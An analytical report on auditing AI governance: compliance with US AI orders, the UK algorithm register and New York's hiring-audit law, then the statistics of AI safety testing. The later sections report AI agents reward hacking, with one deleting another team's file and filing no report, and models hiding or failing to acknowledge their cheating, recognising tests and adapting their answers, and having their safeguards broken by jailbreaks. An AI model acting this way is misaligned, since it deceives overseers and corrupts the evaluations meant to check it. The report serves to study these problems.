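*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) checked whether the US government had carried out two presidential orders and a statute. The first order, from 2019, promoted AI research and told regulators to plan how they would deal with AI. The second, from December 2020, set nine principles for trustworthy AI inside the government. The statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020, required guidance for agencies and planning for AI staff.

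The researchers went through the three texts line by line and listed every instruction, for example that a body "shall publish" a report. This gave them 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched for public evidence that officials had carried out each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous.

The audit verified implementation of 12 of the 45 requirements, or 27 per cent. (The paper's text says 11, but its percentages match only 12.) Agencies had missed the deadline on another seven, including all four of the statute's requirements that had deadlines. The status of the remaining 26 could not be determined, often because the requirement had no deadline or didn't oblige anyone to publish anything. Some of the 12 were implemented late, including guidance on regulating AI that the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office,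 issued about 16 months after it was due.

A percentage of this kind gives trivial and important requirements equal weight. Lawrence and colleagues accept this criticism and published their finding for each requirement so that readers can apply their own weights. They add that agencies had not completed several major items, including government-wide guidance on buying and using AI.

The audit also examined two of the duties agency by agency. Under the 2019 order, agencies with regulatory powers had to publish plans describing their authority over AI. Only five of the 41 agencies that probably had this duty published one. The five that complied include the Department of Energy, whose plan had "None" written in every section, and the Department of Health and Human Services, whose plan listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

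The 2020 order required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, but the rules didn't say whether an agency that used no AI had to publish anything. Lawrence and colleagues therefore counted several groups of agencies, including a group whose use of AI an earlier study had documented.

| Agencies (including sub-agencies) | Number checked | No inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
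| More than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Known to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The last row is the most convincing because the 23 agencies in it had used AI but published no inventory. Many of the 168 agencies in the first row may have had nothing to list.

Even the published inventories had large gaps. Customs and Border Protection runs a facial recognition system for travellers and has a public website about it, but its parent department left the system out of its inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three offices, although another of its offices had claimed more than 60 AI projects two years earlier.

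After Lawrence and colleagues released their first results in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. They welcomed this but warned that compliance was only a proxy for whether agencies were preparing for trustworthy AI, and would stop being a good one if agencies pursued it for its own sake.

### What auditors with access found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can ask for internal records and interview officials, so it does not depend on public documents. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 23 large civilian agencies and found that 10 had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. This is a better result than the Stanford researchers found, but GAO looked at fewer duties, a year later, and at the largest agencies.

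In their AI inventories, 20 of the agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five gave complete information on each use. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

GAO also found one reason for the missing plans: the White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to write one. Lawrence and colleagues had asked the government the same question and received no answer. GAO recommended that the office tell the agencies, but the office disagreed with the recommendation.

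GAO made 35 recommendations in that review. Agencies had implemented four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same report counted 94 AI requirements then in force across the government.

The main exception to this slow record is in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of President Biden's 2023 executive order. It found that by June 2024 agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it selected. Appointing people and setting up committees are among the things governments control most directly. GAO had also closed its recommendation that OMB publish a roadmap for AI policy, because the same order already listed OMB's actions and deadlines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A finding of full compliance therefore remains relevant only while the rule it refers to is in force.

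Under an April 2025 OMB memorandum that replaced Biden's rules, agencies must follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. Government Executive (2026) reported that agencies listed 445 such uses in their latest inventories, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Agencies decide which of their systems are high-impact, and they can later reclassify them. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had reclassified two systems already in use at one of its laboratories as not high-impact, which exempted them from the risk requirements. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, so the new classification may well be right. But an auditor who only calculates the share of high-impact systems that meet the rules would see the department's compliance improve, even if the laboratory had not made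 either system safer.

Some agencies were still struggling in 2026 with the original duty to publish an inventory of their AI uses. The Small Business Administration published its first in March. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its officials told auditors that they could not determine why it had not published one earlier, and blamed poor documentation and staff turnover. Most other agencies now list more uses than before. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the increase was probably due to better reporting, more use of AI and a large jump at NASA.

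### The UK's register of algorithms

In November 2021, the British government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to explain what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it. In February 2024, it announced that central government departments would have to use the template.

Comparing the register with known use is difficult. The National Audit Office reported in March 2024 that 32 of the 87 public bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI, typically in one or two ways. In November 2024, The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the standard became mandatory. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held 33 records by January 2025, which it regarded as slow progress.

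The similarity between the number of bodies (32) and the number of records (33) is a coincidence. The survey took place in autumn 2023 and did not reach every public body, and some of the records came from organisations outside central government, such as police forces. The standard also covers only tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public, so a department can use AI for many internal tasks without having to produce a record.

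A named system is better evidence than a comparison of totals. The Guardian pointed to an AI tool that the Home Office was using in immigration enforcement, where errors can have serious consequences for people. Such a tool is much harder to dismiss as out of scope than a difference between two counts.

### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), New York became the first city in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences between sexes and between racial groups. The employer must also publish a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

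In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker would. In autumn 2023, the students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case any documents had been missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
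|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in New York | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The students could not tell how many of the 95 per cent of employers had broken the law. Some may not use such tools at all, some may have sent the notice to applicants by email, and others may have hidden an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues call this lack of public knowledge "null compliance".

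The wording of the city's rules is largely responsible. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rules, this means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two companies buy the same hiring software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent and the interview and work experience 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30 per cent and the interview 40 per cent, and never lets the score overrule anything else, so it doesn't need one. Applicants and researchers cannot see these weights. Employers decide for themselves whether the audit requirement applies to them, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their decision.

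Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York in order to comply. That is a change in conduct, but nobody knows whether it made the company's hiring fairer.

Wright and colleagues suggest defining the scope by what the software does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. This would give auditors a total number of covered employers against which to measure compliance. It would also cover many employers whose decisions hardly depend on the score, which the narrower wording was presumably meant to avoid. But an audit requirement protects few applicants if nobody can check whether employers are complying.

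### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the responsible city department enforced New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the audit.

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. These are instances of possible non-compliance, not proven violations, but the difference is too large for borderline cases to explain. The department's procedures required city officials to use their own enforcement workbook and consult the city's technology office, but they did neither.

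The department mostly waited for complaints, which was also a weak method. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Applicants also had little reason to complain if they didn't know that software had scored them. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

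The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These steps would address null compliance, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the software can see how much its score affects the hiring decision.

The city also has trouble tracking its own AI. In a 2026 follow-up report, the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report the tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools.

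### A completed audit is still an output

An employer can publish an audit showing severe disparities, keep using the hiring software unchanged, and still comply fully with Local Law 144, though it may violate other discrimination laws. When the law took effect, some news outlets incorrectly described it as making companies prove that their hiring software was free of bias.

The audits report an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum.

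Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but this may partly reflect which audits employers choose to publish. Plaintiffs can use an unfavourable audit against an employer in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Auditors told a related research team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began their search. The researchers don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

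Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024. In this larger set, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so this figure is not directly comparable with the nine in 386, but it makes the first impression of near-universal fairness hard to sustain.

They also found serious faults in how auditors had produced the numbers. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants. Sixteen per cent of the reports used it, and some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits measured that function rather than the hiring tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit on one company's website may include data on few or none of its own applicants.

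Missing information is an even bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom $s$ advanced, and there are $x$ applicants whose group is unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies in the range

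$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the value if all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and the software rejected them all. The upper limit is the value if they all advanced.

In a hypothetical audit, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is a comfortable 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 45/140 (32 per cent), if none advanced, to 85/140 (61 per cent), if all did. With the men's rate still at 50 per cent, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21.

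On these assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share fell to 28 per cent, which is still too high to treat a published ratio as proof of fairness.

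Tracking these figures over time might show whether hiring has improved, but the law makes this difficult. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator and keep old audits online.

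Wright and colleagues argue that the law should ultimately be judged by whether discrimination falls where employers use these systems, and that nobody can tell whether it has. They still see some value in the law because it makes employers stop and measure what their software does. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly what a few employers said about themselves.

### Rating the law and its effects separately

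Anti-money-laundering efforts offer a more developed model. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards that more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow, and countries evaluate one another against them. Until 2013 the evaluators mainly checked whether a country had the right laws and institutions. Since then they have given each country two sets of ratings.

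The first set of ratings covers technical compliance with the FATF's 40 Recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. Assessors rate a country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each recommendation. The second set covers effectiveness, judged by 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities prosecute launderers and whether criminals lose their profits. Assessors rate effectiveness on each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low.

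To judge effectiveness, a team of experts, mostly officials from other countries, first studies the country's risks, since a large financial centre needs different controls from a small farming economy. The country submits statistics and examples of cases. The team then spends about two weeks in the country interviewing police, prosecutors, supervisors and banks. It assesses how far the country is achieving each outcome and what would improve matters. A "substantial" rating means that the country largely achieves the outcome and needs only moderate improvements, while "moderate" means that it needs major improvements. Reviewers from outside the team comment on the draft, and the FATF's members discuss the report before adopting it.

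Under the FATF's methodology, assessors must conclude that a country's system is not effective if the country provides no evidence that it works. In New York, by contrast, missing evidence counts against nobody. An assessor using the FATF's approach could give the city a good mark for having a law on hiring software and a low mark for the law's effectiveness, without having to prove that any employer had broken it.

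The two ratings often differ. In a 2022 review of its standards, the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to take effective action. The gap was especially wide on identifying who really owns companies, where 52 per cent of countries had the necessary laws but only 9 per cent were effective.

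Two individual evaluations show why it is useful to have both ratings.

| Country and year | Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant | Outcomes rated high or substantial |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | 30 of 40 | 8 of 11 |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | 38 of 40 | 8 of 11 |

An index of laws would have ranked the United Kingdom well above the United States, but the assessors found the two countries about equally effective. The US had serious gaps in its rules, for instance on lawyers and estate agents, but its law enforcement was strong.

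Critics doubt that the effectiveness ratings measure effects. Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness: assessing outcomes or ticking boxes?*, argued that many of the FATF's "outcomes" are really activities and outputs. Prosecutions of launderers, for example, can rise every year while the amount of laundered money grows. The FATF has a higher objective of protecting the financial system and society from these crimes, but assessors do not rate countries on it. Pol (2020) later estimated that the whole system intercepts less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. This figure depends on very rough estimates of how much criminal money exists, so it is best read as a sign that the share is small.

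The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (Levi, Reuter and Halliday, 2018) criticised the evaluations for making too little systematic use of data. Different teams may apply the same word to different levels of performance. Officials also have strong reasons to argue over a rating, because the member governments that adopt the reports will be evaluated themselves, and a poor result can put a country on the FATF's public list of places under increased monitoring.

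The British result shows that a careful evaluation can leave much unknown. The United Kingdom received some of the best ratings of any country at about the time its own National Crime Agency thought that criminals might be laundering hundreds of billions of pounds through it every year. Both could be right, because London handles so much money that even a small share is a large sum, and good controls may have kept the total from being larger. To find out whether they did, assessors would need to know what share of the money passing through London is criminal and how that share has changed, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

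## Tests of AI systems as a measure of safety

An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but must read the results to learn about the AI system itself. The share of test runs in which a system does something dangerous is close to an outcome measure because it describes how the system behaves. This makes it more relevant to the OECD's safety principle than any count of laws or safety frameworks.

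Test results are still not true outcomes, because they measure behaviour in a test rather than in use. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests that somebody built. One of its examples is a user who asks for the right dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could cause unintended harm. A hospital would need to know how well the test questions match its own patients' questions.

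### How testers arrive at a failure rate

To measure how often a medicine assistant gives dangerous answers, testers would write a set of questions patients might ask and ask each one several times, since the same model can answer the same question differently. Someone would grade every answer, and the testers would divide the number of dangerous answers by the total. Testing agents takes more preparation because they act as well as answer. Testers build a simulated workplace, give the agent tools and record every step. This tests the model together with the software that lets it use the tools, which Anthropic calls the harness, so the same model may get a different result in a different harness.

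Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, is a good recent example. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly. In one scenario, an agent that was meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table gives results for nine of the 20 models.

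| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, and very different models can have the same average. A model scores 4 per cent if it cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for one kind of task, but the second model would sometimes cheat on every kind of task tested. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can look for such patterns.

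The averages are also uncertain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0 per cent is just above that range and is itself uncertain, so the order of these two models could easily change if the test were repeated. The gap between either of them and Grok 4.7 is far too wide to be due to chance.

More runs narrow the range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system by hacking, but only within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent,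 according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval gives

$$0.141 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.141\times 0.859}{475}}$$

or about 11 to 17 per cent. GPT-5.5, with 54 attempts in the same number of runs (11.4 per cent), is too close to GPT-5.4 for anyone to say which cheats more. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, which Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives as 7.8 per cent. If AISI ran it as often as the others, its gap from GPT-5.4 is probably real.

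### Who decides what counts as a failure

These calculations assume that the grading is accurate, which can matter more than the number of runs. AISI used an AI monitor to read the transcripts because there were thousands of them, too long for people to read carefully. AISI staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats its measured rates as lower bounds. Asking the models about their behaviour could not replace the monitor, because they often failed to acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

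Three audits of cheating on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that many developers use, produced very different results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its logs. A second team found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) later audited 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful runs.

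Part of the difference arises because NIST measured cheating as a share of all runs, while Kouremetis measured it as a share of successful runs only. Models passed 41.5 per cent of the time in Kouremetis's audit, so runs that passed by cheating made up about 15 per cent of all runs, still about 50 times NIST's figure. NIST was also analysing old data collected for other purposes, so newer models may account for some of the rest. NIST warned readers that its figures showed what its tool had detected and were not absolute claims about any model.

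The rate of cheating also depended on the instructions. It fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent when Kouremetis told the models in increasingly strict terms not to cheat, although four models cheated more. A developer could honestly publish either kind of figure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up can shift scores on coding tests by more than the gap between the leading models.

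*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) partly remedies unreliable grading by planting opportunities to cheat in ordinary computing tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used them. This makes grading consistent across models, though an agent that invents a new way to cheat could still go unnoticed.

### Measuring the effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Some tests measure whether a model misbehaves by itself, while others measure whether a determined person can make it help with something harmful despite its developer's safeguards. A pass-or-fail result is of little use for the second kind, because AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

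AISI measured how long its experts took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The finding comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on its research on more than 30 systems.

Testers have long rated safes in the same way, by how many minutes a safe withstands an expert with tools. The measure can show improvement even when no safe is unbreakable. It is also useful for policy, because attacks that take longer deter more people. But the time an attack takes depends on the attackers as well as the safeguards. If AISI's experts become more skilled or get better AI tools, the time will fall even if no developer has weakened its safeguards. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may also publish it, and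 everyone else can then use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. I would therefore treat the 40-fold figure as strong evidence that some safeguards had become harder to break, but as weak evidence about how many people could misuse a model.

Public competitions measure effort by counting attempts. In a Gray Swan challenge that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times (2.8 per cent of attempts). Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

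A small chance per attempt adds up. If an attacker succeeds with probability $p$ each time and makes $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 0.3 per cent success rate per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 231 attempts and a 95 per cent chance after 1,000. At 11.4 per cent, an even chance takes six attempts. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved any breaks, and those who did averaged 133 each. The formula therefore overstates the danger from a typical user and understates the danger from a skilled one.

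Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 per cent, in an earlier challenge it held with AISI. The models, the forbidden behaviours and the competitors all changed between the two challenges, so the fall to 2.8 per cent does not by itself show progress.

### The statistics of rare failures

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

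$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The table applies it to several test sizes.

| Independent runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 43,000 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If a developer tests its medicine assistant 300 times and finds no dangerous answers, the failure rate could still be just under 1%. At that rate, three million patient conversations a year would produce nearly 30,000 dangerous answers.

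The upper bound of 1 per cent holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 questions, each asked ten times. If the assistant always handles a given question the same way, the repeats add no information and the developer has in effect run 30 tests. The upper bound is then nearly 10 per cent. Most real tests fall between full independence and pure repetition, so testers who want to learn about rare failures should usually write more scenarios before they run more repeats.

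Showing that a rare failure has become rarer is even harder. In the invented example of the testing institute, dangerous answers fell from 12 to 7 per 100,000 conversations. Graders would have to check about 600,000 conversations from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual level of significance. At two minutes per conversation, checking both sets would take a pharmacist 40,000 hours.

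An AI grader would be much faster, but its false alarms could far outnumber the dangerous answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms per 100,000 conversations, compared with seven dangerous answers. Pharmacists could read the hundred or so flagged answers and discard the false alarms. They would also have to read a large sample of the answers it had not flagged to estimate how many dangerous ones it had missed.

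Testers can make rare failures easier to find by concentrating on the situations where they are likely. Suppose that an assistant gives a dangerous answer in 5 per cent of conversations in which a patient mentions two particular drugs together, and that such a conversation occurs once in 50,000. Failures of this kind then happen once in a million conversations:

$$\frac{1}{50{,}000}\times 0.05 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

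Testers can estimate the 5 per cent from a few hundred runs. The other number has to come from records of real use, which companies rarely publish. Without that number, a harsh test can show that a failure exists and whether a new model handles it better, but not how often anyone will encounter it. The method also works only for dangers testers have thought of.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which has become doubtful. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use.

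A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 95 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 1 per cent of all runs. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, every failure must come from the remaining 5 per cent of runs, and its failure rate in those is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.05} = 20\%$$

So a measured rate of 1 per cent is compatible with a rate of 20 per cent among unsuspecting models. That is the worst case this arithmetic allows if suspicion only ever makes a model behave better. If suspicion makes no difference, 1 per cent is right. A model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, and Anthropic encourages its models to behave as if the consequences may be real. Some models might behave worse in a test because they assume that nobody can get hurt.

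Anthropic has partly measured how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report released with the model, an investigator reviewed transcripts of automated tests using tools that read a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

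I think the objection is right and the missing number matters most. With a 43 per cent rate of influence, the published failure rates could be far too low or nearly correct. Testers could narrow this down by comparing failure rates on a crude and a realistic version of each scenario. If the rates differed greatly, nobody should use the crude version to predict behaviour in use.

### Tests that differ from real use

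A system may behave differently in use than in a test, even if it never detects that it is being tested, because the situations differ. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) compares AI tests with laboratory experiments, whose results hold for the conditions of the experiment. A model's ability to spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol doesn't show that it can help a user whose own experiment has failed. Batalis argues that several narrow tests together can support a broader claim, and doesn't regard the narrowness of each test as a defect.

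AI agents can behave much worse in use than in tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how they behave in teams. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Most benchmarks test agents one at a time and would have given these agents a good score, so a company that relied on that score would underestimate how often they cheat in teams.

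A different problem arises when testers use a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that this is sound only if a model that fails the stand-in must also be unable to do the dangerous task. If a model could help bring about the dangerous result without the ability that the stand-in tests, failing the stand-in is little evidence of safety. For example, testers might check whether a model can write a certain program from scratch, when an attacker would only need it to adapt an existing one.

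Some newer tests are based on how people actually use AI systems. AISI's RealityTest benchmark measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. AISI built it from the ways real users ask this question, in five languages and in both text and speech. This approach is easier for a question that people often ask chatbots than for rare and dangerous requests.

### Safety scores and general capability

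Developers can also train a model on a test, or on very similar tasks, until its score no longer predicts how it behaves elsewhere. This is another example of Goodhart's law. A developer that never looks at a safety benchmark may still see its score rise because its models are becoming more capable in general.

*Safetywashing* examined how common this was in 2024. Its researchers combined each model's results on general tests into a "capabilities score" and checked how closely the safety benchmarks tracked it across models. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of the benchmarks often did. The areas differed widely:

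| Relation to general capability | Areas of safety testing |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Alignment, truthfulness, oversight of AI by less capable supervisors, resistance to fixed attacks |
| Weak | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
| Negative | Sycophancy (flattering the user), risk of helping to make weapons |

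The title refers to the danger that companies will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. An assistant that gives fewer dangerous answers because it knows more pharmacology is still safer for patients, and I think a benchmark that records the improvement is a valid measure of outcomes. The correlation with capability matters when someone wants to credit the improvement to a safety commitment, because capability would have improved anyway.

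One way to separate safety progress from gains in general ability is to predict a model's safety score from its general ability and compare that with its actual score. Suppose a new model scores 83 on a safety benchmark, its predecessor scored 70, and models as capable as the new one usually score 80. Of the 13-point improvement, 10 points would be expected from greater capability, so at most three can be credited to work specifically on safety. By the same logic, a good score is more impressive in an area where more capable models tend to score worse, since the developer had to work against that trend.

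The results for 2024 describe models that are now obsolete, and many of today's tests measure what agents do rather than what they know. In its July 2026 tests of five models, AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempts to cheat, and concluded that the way developers train a model strongly shapes this behaviour. Five models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But if AISI is right, cheating rates reflect developers' choices more than many of the older benchmarks did, which makes them a better candidate for tracking whether a promise is kept.

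The newer tests also differ on which model is safest overall. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of resistance to instructions hidden in outside content, but the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Company safety indices that average such tests will hide these differences.

### Hidden tests, real use and outside testers

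Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is the standard defence against developers training towards a test, whether deliberately or because the questions were on the internet. However, it prevents outsiders from judging whether the hidden scenarios are sensible. Keeping items private also works less well when the tester helps the developer. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. This is good for safety, but a retest with the same attacks would overstate the improvement. Testers need new attacks each time, as well as some old ones so that results can be compared over time.

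Monitoring real use avoids most of the problems of artificial tests, because the requests are real and a model has much less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor how their models behave when their own staff use them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes this monitoring at length and lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. However, staff at an AI company are not typical users, and the developer holds all the records. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor seem to be weakening, based on AISI's tests of models before release. Monitoring is also poor at catching failures that nobody notices at the time, so it can supplement tests but not replace them.

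Developers also choose which results to publish, and independent replication guards against this. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore all the useful scenarios. Public bodies have begun to agree on methods. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published step-by-step guidance for outside evaluators in July.

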